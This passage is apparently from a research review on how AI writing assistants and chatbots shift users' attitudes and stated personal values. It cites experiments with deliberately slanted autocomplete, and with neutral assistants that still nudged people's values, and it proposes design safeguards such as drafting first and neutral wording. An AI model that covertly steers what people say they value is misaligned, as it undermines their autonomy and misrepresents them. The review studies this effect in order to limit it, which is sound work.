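Suppose the user in the promotion example accepts "family comes first for me", finds it a bit generic, and adds, "I see my dad every Thursday and I'd hate to lose that." The user wrote all of the second sentence, and it is true. But the Thursdays were the original reason for refusing, and now they illustrate a principle that the assistant supplied. The question of whether the user is scared is also gone.

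A rejected suggestion can still affect the text. Two participants who disagreed with the assistant found themselves arguing against it, so they wrote about the topic its suggestions raised. For example, a user who deletes "family comes first" and types "It's not really about family" is still writing about family.

Bhat and colleagues sorted the text and suggestions in the logs into 20 topics. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in the person's post by 3.97. When the researchers counted only the text people had typed themselves, the odds still rose by a factor of 1.65. If a topic would otherwise have a 25% chance of appearing, these increases would raise that chance to about 57% and 35%, respectively.

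The figures probably overstate the assistant's effect. Its suggestions continued whatever the person was writing, so someone already writing about loneliness was more likely to see a suggestion about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues say the work is "not strictly causal". The comparison between randomly assigned groups gives stronger evidence. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their posts to addiction, bullying and loneliness than unaided writers did, and people with the supportive one devoted more to global connections and to friends and family.

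### Believing what one has written

Miller's explanation of motivational interviewing, that people move towards positions they hear themselves argue for, also applies to writing. Jakesch and colleagues draw on the psychologist Daryl Bem's 1972 self-perception theory, which holds that people who lack a firm attitude infer one from their own behaviour, much as an onlooker would. Someone who has just written three sentences praising social media may conclude that they favour it.

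Bhat and colleagues cite research on self-persuasion, which finds that people are influenced more by arguments they produce or develop themselves than by arguments from outside sources, especially when they feel free to choose. Both theories make the third stage of reactive writing more worrying than the second, because a person who supports a suggested sentence with their own experience is partly persuading themselves, while a person who only accepts the sentence does little of this.

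One less troubling explanation is that a suggestion may remind people of a drawback they would have counted anyway had they thought of it, which is closer to help than to steering. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new information explains the whole effect, because the slant was present from people's first sentences and did not build up as they read more arguments. The static-text result also counts against this explanation. But autocomplete makes people look at each suggestion and decide on it, so they may take in the arguments more thoroughly than they would from a page of text. The comparison with static text therefore shows that the format matters, but not that the act of writing causes the effect.

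Alternatively, people may have answered the survey to be consistent with what they had just written, in which case the assistant changed what they said but not what they believed. Jakesch and colleagues put some distance between the writing task and the main survey question to make people less inclined to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted, and they think the shift was probably temporary. A value statement may last longer than a survey answer because people keep it. Someone who rereads "family comes first for me" in a journal a month later sees a sentence they apparently wrote, with no record that it came from the grey text.

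### Warnings, and showing people the AI's values

Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warning participants about the assistant's bias, either before or after they used it, did not reduce its effect on their attitudes.

Warning people beforehand that the assistant is slanted gives them a reason to be suspicious, but it doesn't supply the considerations that the assistant leaves out. Most of the suggested sentences also look reasonable on their own, so even someone who knew about the slant could fairly conclude that many of them weren't wrong.

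The failure of the later warning is harder to interpret, and it matters more for value elicitation because one way to check for steering is to tell a person how a statement came about and ask whether they still accept it. People in this experiment learned about the bias and still stayed closer to the assistant's position. They may have reconsidered the arguments and found them good, in which case the influence was legitimate. Or they may have been unable to undo the influence because they had developed their own reasons for the view and couldn't tell which ones they would have had without the assistant. An average attitude score can't distinguish between these explanations. A system that runs this check should ask for reasons as well as a yes or no, and should show users their original words for comparison.

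Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, report an apparent success for disclosing an AI's values to users. They asked GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, including how important family, friends, leisure, politics, work and religion are. They showed a bar chart of its answers to some participants before two short writing tasks with autocomplete. The 149 participants, about half from India and half from the United States, wrote about things such as a favourite food or festival, or wrote to their boss to ask for two weeks' leave.

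On average, the AI supplied 36% of the final text for people who did not see the chart and 24% for those who saw it and went straight to writing. The latter group's essays also resembled one another less, and 60% contained personal details such as a family tradition, compared with 39% without the chart.

These results are fragile. Gao and colleagues tested three versions of the chart, and only this one reduced the AI's share by a statistically significant amount. In the other two, participants answered the values questions themselves before seeing the chart, and one of those versions showed their answers beside the AI's. The researchers expected that comparison to work best, but it did no better than the plain chart. The reported test also seems to overstate the evidence by counting each person's two essays as independent observations. Its degrees of freedom (156) match the 158 essays in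 the two groups rather than the 79 people who wrote them.

The chart also did not describe the suggestions very well, since most of them were neutral on the values it showed. If the effect is real, people may have been reacting to the general idea that an AI has values, which could make them more careful about its text whatever the chart shows.

### Using less AI text and being influenced less

These two papers measured different outcomes, so they don't show that one warning failed and the other worked. Gao and colleagues measured reliance, the share of the final text that came from the AI, while Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured attitudes. Gao and colleagues did ask people about their values, but they used the answers to work out how far each person differed from the AI, not to test whether the AI had changed anyone's values.

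Reliance and attitude change can come apart in either direction, as a few possible reactions to "family comes first for me" show.

| What the user does | AI's share of the text | Possible effect on the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts it to get the task over with | High | Little or none |
| Accepts it because they were about to type the same thing | High | None |
| Deletes it, then explains in their own words why family matters most | Zero | They have built a case for the assistant's idea |
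| Deletes it and argues that family isn't the reason | Zero | They may have rejected the idea but not the topic |

The third row complicates the case for disclosure. If self-persuasion works as Bhat and colleagues suggest, prompting people to include more about themselves in a text could strengthen the influence of an idea that came from the AI. The personal details in the essays from Gao and colleagues' study may show that people departed from the assistant's defaults, or that they personalised them. A study would need to measure both reliance and attitudes to tell which.

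The chart has a further drawback in a system that elicits values, because a bar showing that the AI rates family as very important would show users content before they had said anything. A short statement that suggestions come from an AI and may leave things out carries less of that risk, but it resembles the kind of warning that failed.

### Feeling like the author

Some designers try to preserve writers' feeling that a text is their own. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) had 176 people write an email unaided, a project proposal with generic AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an assistant presented as a style and tone coach. For a random half of the participants, GPT-4o first described their style from a writing sample and then imitated that style.

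People found writing with AI easier but felt less ownership of the texts. On a 7-point scale, ownership fell by 1.03 points for the proposal and 0.85 for the cover letter. Presenting the assistant as a coach did not prevent the drop. Matching the person's style restored 0.43 points and raised the AI's share of the text by five percentage points.

In professional writing, it may be worthwhile for people to write less and still feel more like the author, but in a value statement this is a hazard. A suggestion such as "Honestly, family just comes first for me" might sound more like the user than "I value family over career advancement" does, and would be harder to recognise as a substitution. How strongly people feel that a statement is their own is therefore a poor measure of whether its content came from them.

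Without style matching, the coach's suggestions tended towards generic enthusiasm and sometimes sounded more confident than the surrounding draft. Suggestions about values could similarly turn a hesitant preference into a firm one. Matching a user's style won't necessarily preserve the hesitation, since someone can be plain-spoken about something they are unsure of.

Zhang and colleagues also recommend showing suggestions only when the writer asks for them, limiting each to a sentence, and keeping them grey until the writer accepts them. These are sensible ideas, especially the first, which would prevent the interruptions that Bhat and colleagues' participants complained about. But every AI-assisted task in Zhang and colleagues' study had all three features, so we can't tell from the results whether any of them helps. Participants also used each kind of assistance for only one kind of document,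 so part of the apparent loss of ownership could come from the difference between an email and a proposal. The comparison between Emma and the generic assistant has the same problem. The design isolates only the effect of style matching.

### From slanted assistants to ordinary ones

Most assistants have no hidden instruction to argue one side. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant to find out what was possible, and Bhat and colleagues caution that the persuasive effects may depend on that slant. GPT-3 was hard to keep on the assigned side because it tended to continue in the direction the writer had taken. An ordinary assistant may therefore be less likely to reverse someone's view than to reinforce their first version of it, which is a problem if that version was a guess.

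An assistant can also have a slant that nobody intended. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI suggestions made Indian participants' writing more uniform and led them to describe their own culture from a Western perspective. The study's topics, such as food and festivals, are much closer to personal values than the death penalty is. But the study examined only what people wrote, not whether their values changed.

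Extrapolating from public issues to personal values is the larger step. Jakesch and colleagues picked social media because people had mixed views and were willing to deliberate. People have better evidence about their own lives than about the effects of social media, and some of Bhat and colleagues' participants turned down suggestions because they had not experienced what the text described. Someone who hasn't spoken to their sister in years might reject "Family comes first" for the same reason. But nobody can look up the right answer to what a person values, and many people have no settled answer. Self-perception theory predicts the most influence in such cases. There is therefore good reason to think that the same process applies to personal values, but the effect sizes cannot be assumed to carry over, because no experiment here measured how far a suggestion moved someone's account of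 their own values.

The interface also differs. A chatbot normally replies after the user sends a message, so it can't interrupt a half-formed sentence as autocomplete does. But it may still supply a polished sentence for the user to judge, and then the second and third stages can follow.

Even before better data is available, designers should switch off autocomplete in the box where a person first answers a question about their values, because that is where the person is most likely to be pausing to think. Mor Naaman, who worked on both attitude experiments, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI, so that "at least I know that the seed [of the idea] is mine".

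## Experiments on writing a draft before the AI responds

A designer can build Naaman's habit into an interface. The screen shows an open question, such as "What's on your mind about this decision?", above an empty box. No AI content appears until the person has written and saved an answer. The draft then stays in view while they talk to the AI, which asks questions about it but does not write for them.

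Small design details can defeat the purpose of having people write first. Grey example text in the box ("family, security, creativity") suggests answers, even though it disappears when the person starts typing. An opening question that frames the topic, such as "How do you balance family and career?", does the same. Saving the draft preserves a version that can't be changed unnoticed in later conversation. If the draft scrolls off the screen, the person will find it easiest to build on the AI's most recent sentence.

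The user in the promotion example had, in a sense, already written a draft. They wrote about the Thursdays, and about being noble or scared, before the system replied, and its first reply still replaced their version with "I value family over career advancement." How much drafting first helps therefore depends heavily on what happens after the AI responds, and the experimental results are less encouraging for that stage than for the drafting itself.

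Writing a draft before the AI responds might reduce anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first information received, and might also give the model better input. A person who first reads "family" in the AI's response may spend the whole conversation deciding how much family matters and never mention a fear they would have written about on their own. Someone who types only "help me work out what I value" leaves the model to fill the gaps with common phrases, whereas a paragraph about their own life gives it particulars. There is some evidence that models distort people's views less when they receive a full paragraph. Experiments that vary whether people write before or after seeing the AI's response mostly test the effect on anchoring.

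### Feeling in charge

In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to think of arguments for an assigned claim, either that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain health conditions or that urine can make a jellyfish sting worse. Half of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 from the start. For the other half, the button that opened the AI panel stayed disabled until they had saved at least three ideas of their own.

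| Average result | AI from the start | Own ideas first |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (1 to 7) | 3.42 | 4.40 |
| Ownership (1 to 7) | 3.97 | 4.99 |
| Confidence in own creativity (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 5.30 |
| Credit given to the AI (1 to 7) | 5.37 | 4.23 |
| Overlap with the AI's ideas | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Number of ideas submitted | 3.87 | 5.57 |

All of these differences except the last were statistically significant. Confidence also fell during the task, from 5.09 to 4.63, among people who had the AI from the start, but it barely changed among those who wrote first. One person in the AI-first group said the speed of the AI "devalues the time that goes into my own thought process". A user who felt that way might not bother to write down their reasons for seeing their father.

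The autonomy result is weaker than it looks because the score partly reflects the procedure. Qin and colleagues measured autonomy with two questions, which asked whether people felt that they were writing with the AI's help or that the AI was writing with theirs. People who had just written three ideas alone could truthfully answer that they were doing the writing. The overlap score has a similar problem, since it includes the ideas people wrote before they saw any AI text, which they can't have copied from it. It also adds up similarity across all the suggestions a person received, so it would rise for anyone who requested more of them. The experiment shows that people who write first have some ideas of their own on the page, but not that they resist the AI's ideas any better afterwards.

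Participants also argued for a claim about jellyfish rather than something they believed, and they were told not to worry about whether their arguments were true. Writing first added a little over two minutes, which seems short for a statement someone may keep for years.

*LLM Asks, You Write* (Chen, Rau and Ma, 2025) comes closer to personal values because its participants wrote about their own lives and relationships. Each of 16 people from Tsinghua University wrote two short pieces. For one, they prompted a Chinese language model in the usual way and could use whatever text it produced. For the other, the model asked them questions and they did the writing. Being asked questions raised their sense of agency (5.79 against 5.24), ownership and self-expression, with no increase in mental workload. They also spent 57% of the session writing, compared with 39% in the usual mode.

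Two days later, the participants reread both pieces and rated the one written in answer to questions as somewhat more authentic, at 76.5 on average against 68.9. But they presumably remembered how each piece came about, and Chen and colleagues cite research showing that people place more value on rewards they earn through their own effort. The ratings may therefore reflect the participants' effort as much as the text. The question-asking version also offered creative suggestions when needed and would polish the draft on request, so the study doesn't show what a model that only asked questions would do.

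Questions also let the AI control which considerations come up. If it asks the user in the promotion example "What would your dad want you to do?", the user writes the whole answer, but it will be about their dad's wishes.

### When the AI's version arrives second

In *Creative Momentum Transfer*, Fan, Liu and colleagues asked 247 people, in two rounds of five to seven minutes each, to propose ways to reduce plastic pollution in cities. Some people saw two or three GPT-4 suggestions in the first round, others saw the same suggestions only at the start of the second, and a control group never saw them. The suggestions appeared under the heading "AI-generated ideas" or "Ideas from others".

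Expert judges rated the proposals written with early suggestions as the most creative. When the early suggestions carried the AI label, the proposals averaged 6.01 out of 7, compared with 4.94 in the control group. Proposals written with early suggestions were also the closest in meaning to the AI's text. The researchers measured this with software that represents the meaning of a text as numbers, and found an average distance from the suggestions of 0.59 in the early, labelled group and 0.84 in the control group.

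People who saw the suggestions late provide better evidence about drafting first, because they had already written a proposal. Their second proposals moved towards the AI's text by up to 0.23, the largest shift of any group. Fan and colleagues call this a pivot and link it to more divergent thinking, but by their own measure the shift was towards the AI's text. Their published averages imply that the late, labelled group ended about 0.63 away from that text, almost as close as the group that saw the suggestions first.

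Participants may have been sensible to move towards the suggestions, since the second round invited them to refine their ideas or develop new ones, and some ways of reducing plastic waste are better than others. One participant said of the late suggestion, "I realized there was an entirely different angle I could explore." A user who said that about their refusals of the promotion might have discovered something or just abandoned a better account of their own, and the distance score would be the same either way.

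People who saw the suggestions labelled as AI-generated ended up closer to them than people who saw them under the heading "Ideas from others" (0.61 against 0.73), even though 64% of those without the AI label correctly suspected an AI. Designers therefore can't assume that labelling AI suggestions will make people follow them less, even in a system that asks people to write first.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, separated the first answer from the final one more clearly. They asked 150 people in Spain to read witness testimony and judge how likely a defendant was to be guilty. Participants saw an assessment, scripted by the researchers but presented as an AI system's, either before or after making their own judgement. In one of three cases, the assessment contradicted the testimony.

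In that case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing it. But everyone also had to confirm or modify the AI's assessment. At that step, only 43.2% of those who had judged first were right, which was not significantly better than the 34.2% in the other group. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases also found that judging first made people's own initial answers more accurate but did little to improve the decision that followed.

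Only 16.7% of participants in the first experiment endorsed the AI's wrong assessment. The options were high, medium and low, so the remaining errors must have been "medium" verdicts, from people who neither followed the AI nor held to the evidence. Similarly, a user stating their values might reject "I value family over career advancement" but, after reading it, change "just scared" to "a bit hesitant about the change".

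Other experiments are more favourable to answering first. In one by Buçinca and colleagues, described by Agudo and colleagues, people chose an ingredient to replace in a meal. When the AI's advice was incorrect, those who committed to an answer before seeing it did better than those who saw it first, though some still followed it. In another, by Green and Chen, people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again. They were most accurate when they made a prediction, saw an algorithm's assessment, and then answered again.

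In the guilt experiments, participants gave their final answer by editing the AI's assessment rather than their own earlier judgement, which may help explain the weaker result. A value-elicitation system can instead keep the user's saved draft as the final text unless they change it, and show the AI's questions and suggestions beside it. This seems a sensible precaution, although none of these experiments compared the two arrangements.

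### Outlining alone, and judging independently

Sometimes people will want the AI to do the writing. Hosanagar and Ahn (2024), in *Designing Human and Generative AI Collaboration*, tested how much it helps if people do the thinking first. In their experiment, 285 students wrote a 1,000-word story unaided, then another the next day with ChatGPT under one of three randomly assigned arrangements. In the first, the AI did everything and the student accepted or rejected the results. In the second, the student and the AI worked together at every stage. In the third, the student came up with the idea and outline alone, and the AI then drafted and edited the story.

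The researchers measured how similar the stories within each group were. Stories from the accept-or-reject group were the most alike (0.779), followed by those from full collaboration (0.743), those from students who had outlined alone (0.710), and the unaided stories from the day before (0.647). Thinking alone first therefore preserved some but not all of the variety among writers. Raters also judged the accept-or-reject stories lowest in quality, by about a third of a point on a 7-point scale. As the AI did more of the creative work, fewer stories were young adult fiction, which Hosanagar and Ahn associate with personal experience, and more were fantasy, crime or science fiction. This shift is harmless in a short story, but an AI helping with a value statement should keep the writer's personal experience.

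A more radical way to protect a person's first answer is never to show them the AI's answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, simulated a procedure in which a person and an AI judge the same case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. The simulation used more than 41,000 existing human judgements from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. In every dataset, the procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice, and the overall gain was 4.45 percentage points.

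This is good evidence for independent judgement where a right answer exists, but little of it applies to values, because no second person can break a tie about whether the user is devoted or scared. The gain also depended on the AI usually being right. In the 77% of cases where it was, the procedure beat AI advice by 10.4 points. When the AI was wrong, the procedure did 11.9 points worse than AI advice, because the second person often made the same mistake. If a user and a model independently arrive at "family comes first", they too may have made the same mistake, since the phrase is common both in the user's life and in the model's training data.

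In the nearest equivalent for values, the user and the AI would each write a statement from the same conversation without seeing the other's. But the user would then have to settle any disagreement, which would put them back in the position of receiving AI advice.

When the AI disagreed with the initial judgement of people in that position, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. Berger and colleagues regard this stubbornness as a weakness because it wastes good advice, but it would give some protection to a user with a draft about Thursdays. However, the researchers analysed every judgement as a choice between two answers, so their figures can't show partial retreats like the "medium" verdicts in the guilt experiments. Nearly everything in a value statement is a matter of degree, so a user can retreat in this way by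 giving up one adjective at a time.

### Fidelity to a person's values

None of these experiments measured whether the final text was faithful to what the person valued. They measured autonomy, originality, creativity and accuracy. Accuracy can't be measured without a correct answer to check against, and a system could do well on the other three while misrepresenting its users. The user in the promotion example could feel entirely in charge when choosing "I value family over career advancement", or write a statement unlike anyone else's or anything the AI suggested, and still be wrong about why they keep saying no. A commonplace sentence such as "I love my dad" might be more faithful than an original one.

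A direct trial is hard to design because measuring fidelity requires the person's original words, and people who see AI content first never produce any. Researchers could collect a paragraph from everyone a week beforehand, but then everyone in the sample would have drafted first. Writing it might also commit participants to a view, as Jakesch and colleagues feared.

The better measure for such a trial is probably whether people still endorse their statements later. Researchers would randomly assign people to write first or to see the AI's ideas first. A month later, they would show each person in both groups their own statement among several others written from the same facts, and ask which one fits best and why. The answers would not distinguish a statement that was true from the start from one the person has since grown into, but they would at least show whether writing first leaves people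 with statements they continue to recognise as theirs.

### What people leave out

The main drawback of drafting first is that drafts have gaps, and an AI that followed a draft perfectly would preserve them. The internship students who overlooked many of their own objectives were not unusual. Across three studies, Bond and colleagues found that people left out nearly half of the objectives they later called relevant, and the same thing happened at a high-tech firm making strategic decisions. A user who writes one paragraph and then rejects every suggestion may therefore leave out half of what they care about.

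The obvious remedy is to let people write an unaided list first and then prompt them for omissions. Later experiments by Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), reported in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, compared several kinds of prompt. People saw sample objectives, received category names for organising their objectives, or were challenged to do better, with or without a warning that important objectives were missing. Category names and the challenge with a warning both increased the number of objectives people produced without lowering their quality. The other prompts helped less.

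This is convenient for anyone trying to limit steering, because the challenge supplies no content at all and a category name supplies very little. Sample objectives, which put finished ideas in front of people, were among the less effective prompts. A system can therefore start with the prompts that add least:

1. The person writes and saves an answer with no AI content in view.
2. The system tells them that first answers usually leave out important things and asks what else matters, without naming anything.
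3. It shows a few broad categories, such as "the work itself", "health" and "other people".
4. It asks about specific possibilities, and the person adds any that matter in their own words.

In the promotion example, the user saves the message about Thursdays. When challenged in the second step, they mention that the new job means managing eleven people, which they would hate. The word "health" reminds them that their father's eyesight is failing. In the fourth step, the system asks whether money plays any part, and the user says no.

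The later steps bring back some steering, because the system is again choosing which considerations to raise. A list that includes "health" and omits "faith" makes health more likely to come up. Even the challenge implies that something is missing, and a user who had already said everything might invent a concern to comply. Bond and colleagues found no loss of quality from the challenge, but people can list sensible objectives that they don't hold. The internship students rated the bogus objective low, but a flattering suggestion, such as "being there for the people who need me", would be a harder test.

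Unlike having the AI speak first, though, this sequence lets the system keep the user's first draft unchanged and record which prompt came before each addition. If the father's eyesight appears only after the word "health", the user and anyone checking the final statement can see that. The system can also vary the order of the categories between users so that one order doesn't push everyone the same way.

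The system should be careful about asking users to justify each addition on the spot, because that invites the self-persuasion that Bhat and colleagues describe. It is safer to wait a day or two, then show the original points and the additions together, unlabeled and in random order, and ask the user to cross out whatever doesn't belong. The user should review the original points too, since "noble or just scared" was only a first attempt.

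## Experiments on neutral wording and non-directive conversation

A system that waits for the user's draft still has to ask something about it, and the words of a question can suggest what a good answer would be. In the promotion example, the system could ask about the same weekly visits in three ways:

- "What makes you so devoted to your Thursdays with your dad?"
- "What makes you cling to your Thursdays with your dad?"
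- "What makes you keep your Thursdays with your dad?"

"Devoted" implies praise for the visits, which the user can accept by explaining how much their father means to them. "Cling" implies criticism, so the user has to defend the visits or admit to a weakness. Either way, a user who answers in good faith starts from a judgment that the system conveyed with one word. "Keep" leaves open whether the visits are admirable.

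Some loaded words are harder to spot. "Opportunity" is an ordinary word for a job offer, but it implies that refusing would be a waste. Even "promotion" means a step up, although here the user chose the word.

### Survey experiments on single words

Survey researchers test wording with split-ballot experiments, in which random halves of a sample answer two versions of a question. Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* describes a classic example that Donald Rugg reported in 1941. Rugg asked half of his sample whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. In the first half, 75% said it should not allow the speeches, but only 54% of the second half said it should forbid them, even though not allowing a speech is the same as forbidding it.

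According to Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, Rugg thought "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more apparent. *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, which reports four experiments with 1,008 German adults, offers a later explanation that is more useful for value elicitation. It attributes the gap between answers to the "forbid" and "allow" questions to indifferent people, who say no to both because they don't want to endorse either position. An undecided user might likewise say no to both "Should you take the promotion?" and "Should you turn it down?" A system that asked only the first question would record that the user had refused the promotion.

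Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, examined whether the choice between "forbid" and "allow" changes people's attitudes or only their answers. *The Meanings of 'Yes' and 'No'* later concluded that people with similar attitudes translate them into different answers depending on the verb. If so, the verb does not change their opinions. This is only partly reassuring for someone writing a value statement, because the statement is itself an answer, and they may rely on it long after forgetting the question.

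Asking whether to "forbid" something or "not allow" it does not always change people's answers. Frankovic notes that in the 1989 General Social Survey, an American survey, 34% would forbid a speech by an admitted communist and 35% would not allow it. In the same survey, however, 19% thought the law should forbid marriages between Black and white people, while 32% thought it should not allow them.

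The words a survey question uses for a policy can substantially change people's answers. Smith's *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* compared American surveys from 1968 to 1985 and found that support for more help averaged 39 percentage points higher when the question mentioned the poor than when it mentioned welfare. In the 1985 General Social Survey, 64.7% of people said the country spent too little on "assistance to the poor", while 19.3% said the same about "welfare".

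Connotation may not explain the whole difference, because welfare is a set of programmes and the poor are people. Smith found better support for the idea that "welfare" makes people think of waste than for the common view that it is a code word for race. Attitudes on race were about as closely related to one wording as to the other. But people who opposed more welfare spending tended to complain about their own taxes, whereas people who opposed more spending on the poor did not. Smith also looked up "welfare" in nine dictionaries and found no negative connotation in any of them, so a developer who used a dictionary to compile a list of banned words would have missed it.

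Rasinski's *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending* analysed similar experiments on other issues, run from 1984 to 1986. For five issues, the two versions of the question used different labels, such as "law enforcement" and "halting the rising crime rate". Three of the five (crime, drugs and welfare) showed consistent effects in all three years. For six other issues, one version added a verb that implied a good outcome, and only two of those issues showed consistent effects. Many words that look loaded therefore make little difference, and it's hard to predict which ones will matter.

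Education did not protect people from the effects of wording. In 1984, 51.0% of those who had been to college said the country spent too little on "solving the problems of big cities", but only 17.9% said so about "assistance to big cities". Among people who had not finished high school, the gap was smaller (49.3% against 30.0%). The same change in wording can also affect one group but not another. In 1985, 67.9% of conservatives wanted more spent on "dealing with drug addiction" and 43.9% wanted more spent on "drug rehabilitation", while moderates gave nearly the same answer to both. A word such as "duty" could similarly sound warm to one user and oppressive to another, and a developer who looked only at averages would miss the difference.

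These surveys were about public policy, which people know less well than they know their own fathers, so the experiments don't measure how much the word "devoted" would sway a user. They do show that changing one word can affect the answers of even well-informed people who are trying to answer honestly.

### Words without a neutral equivalent

Replacing "devoted" with "keep" works because the question only needed to name an action. Neutral wording is harder to find when a judgment is part of a word's meaning. Philosophers call words like this thick concepts, and people need many of them to talk about their values, including "loyal", "selfish", "brave" and "fair". A neutral paraphrase of "loyal" might be "keeps seeing his father even when it is hard for him", but that also describes a man who visits because he is afraid of losing his inheritance. To distinguish him from a loyal son, one has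 to know what people admire about loyalty. Similarly, "selfish" means more than putting one's own interests first, since a patient who skips a friend's party to recover from surgery does that without being selfish.

The user in the promotion example wrote "noble or just scared", and both adjectives are loaded. Suppose a system with a strict rule against loaded words reported that the user was unsure "whether this is for his sake or out of reluctance". This changes what the user said, even though it sounds even-handed. The user was asking whether refusing the promotion deserved respect, but "for his sake" only gives a motive, and people can do things for a parent's sake that they later consider foolish. The user also said they would miss the Thursdays, so the visits may be as much for their own sake as for their father's. "Reluctance" omits the fear. On Taylor's account, deciding between "noble"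 and "scared" is the evaluation itself, so the rule would remove the question the user came to work on.

A prompt that limits the rule to the system's own words could read:

> Describe actions and events, not character. Use a word that praises or criticises what the user describes only if the user used it first, and put it in quotation marks. Ask about a choice in both directions, and accept "I don't know" as an answer.

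When a user says loaded words such as "noble" and "scared" and the meaning is unclear, the system can ask what they mean by "noble". It should also ask about "scared", because asking about only one would be selective reflection.

Dictionaries are little help in identifying loaded words, so developers can try a substitution test on the system's own questions. They replace each suspect word with one that fits the same facts but implies the opposite judgment, such as "clingy" for "devoted" or "gamble" for "opportunity". If the substitution would probably change how someone answers, the original word is loaded too. A developer with many users can also run a split-ballot experiment, giving each wording to a random half of them. This would measure the word's average effect on answers, but it wouldn't show which individual answers would have been different with the other wording.

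### An early test of a neutral assistant

A model can use plain words and still favour one side, so designers often add a non-directive prompt. In an early experiment, this approach looked fairly safe.

In *Exploring the Impact of AI Value Alignment in Collaborative Ideation*, Guo, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024) asked 180 Americans to come up with practical plans for tasks such as running a community garden or designing a better supermarket. Each person worked once alone and once with an assistant built on GPT-4. The researchers randomly assigned the assistant to support one side of a value question, support the other, or stay neutral and consider the benefits and consequences of both. For the supermarket, the two sides were automating work for efficiency and keeping human jobs.

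GPT-4 then rated how far each plan leaned towards one side, from 0 to 10. Three people also rated half of the plans on economic topics, and their scores agreed well with GPT-4's (correlation 0.84). Plans averaged 7.49 with the assistant that favoured the high end of the scale and 3.65 with the one that favoured the low end. Plans written with the neutral assistant averaged 5.51, and the difference from the 5.91 average for people working alone was not statistically significant.

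But the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. With about 60 people in each group, a simple comparison has about an even chance of detecting a d of 0.37, the smallest effect in Rahman and colleagues' later experiment. The rating also covered only the value the researchers had chosen. If a neutral assistant had made people's supermarket plans more ambitious without changing their views on automation, the rating would have shown no influence.

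People were also poor judges of how much the assistant influenced them. How strongly they agreed that it had influenced their answer was unrelated to how much the values in their plans changed between the two tasks (a correlation of -0.001).

### The thinking-partner experiment

Unlike Guo and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues measured participants' own values and did not use slanted assistants. Each of their 200 participants considered three dilemmas posted on Reddit. In one, someone had to choose between a better-paid, more senior job in another city and staying where they were with a partner who liked living there. In another, an 18-year-old wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. In the third, a 23-year-old who cared for a sibling with a learning disability had signed a lease two hours away, just as the family's finances were getting worse. For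 each dilemma, participants wrote at least 30 words of advice, then rated how much each of 19 short portraits of people resembled them.

AI was available only for the second dilemma, and the researchers varied the order so that each dilemma came second for some people. Three groups of 50 talked with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, shown on screen only as an AI assistant and thinking partner. All three had the same non-directive prompt, which told them not to advocate for any values. The published part describes the model's role as helping the reader reason, "never telling them what to recommend and never settling it for them".

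Every conversation opened with the same scripted message, which asked for "the main things worth weighing here". Participants then wrote whatever they liked, and could move on after five messages or ten minutes. The script kept participants from opening with which way they leaned and having the model agree with them. It also meant the model listed considerations before the participant had contributed any, which is the reverse of having the person draft first.

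The control group of 50 read a fixed text of about 350 words on the same screen, under the same "thinking partner" label. To write it, the researchers had the three models restate the facts and considerations already in each dilemma, then had a language model merge the results. Unlike this text, the live models could introduce new considerations.

The main outcome is each person's average rating of seven portraits minus their average rating of ten others. The seven describe personal concerns, such as achievement, power and independence, and the ten describe social concerns, such as tradition, security and care for others. Before participants encountered any AI, all four groups leaned towards social concerns, with average scores between -0.29 and -0.47.

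After the conversations, average scores in all three chatbot groups had crossed to the personal side of the scale. Compared with the change in the control group, scores rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT (d = 0.51), 0.38 with Claude (d = 0.46) and 0.31 with Gemini (d = 0.37). The differences between the three chatbots were too small to distinguish from chance.

Most of the change came from higher ratings for achievement and power. Ratings for care for others barely changed in absolute terms, and looked lower only because people's overall ratings had risen. These results don't show that ten minutes with a chatbot made people selfish, and "selfish" is a loaded word for wanting to succeed.

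By the third dilemma, which everyone did without AI, the gaps between the chatbot groups and the control group had shrunk to between -0.06 and 0.08. Scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points in the chatbot groups, but about a third of the narrowing came from a 0.11-point rise in the control group. Doing the tasks repeatedly may have moved everyone a little towards the personal side. The topic had also changed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the shift would have returned if people had gone back to the dilemma they discussed with the AI.

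A shift that fades within minutes is still a problem if the person writes a value statement during those minutes. Rahman and colleagues note that a profile of someone's values taken right after a conversation may partly reflect what the conversation brought to mind. They suggest measuring values beforehand, using a separate method, or asking again later. Asking again later is the easiest option for a value statement. The system can save the statement as provisional and ask the user about it the next day.

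### Ratings that did not predict the shift

Participants rated the AI on seven measures, including response quality, likeability, intelligence and trust. Together, these ratings explained 7.5% of the variation in how much people shifted, which was not statistically significant. The control group rated its fixed text almost as favourably as the other participants rated their conversations. A company that monitored only user satisfaction would not have detected the shifts.

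None of these ratings measured whether people felt influenced, so the experiment doesn't show that they failed to notice the influence. Guo and colleagues did ask participants about this, but the answers were no more informative. Rahman and colleagues had 150 people in the chatbot groups, too few to rule out a modest relationship between liking a model and being influenced by it.

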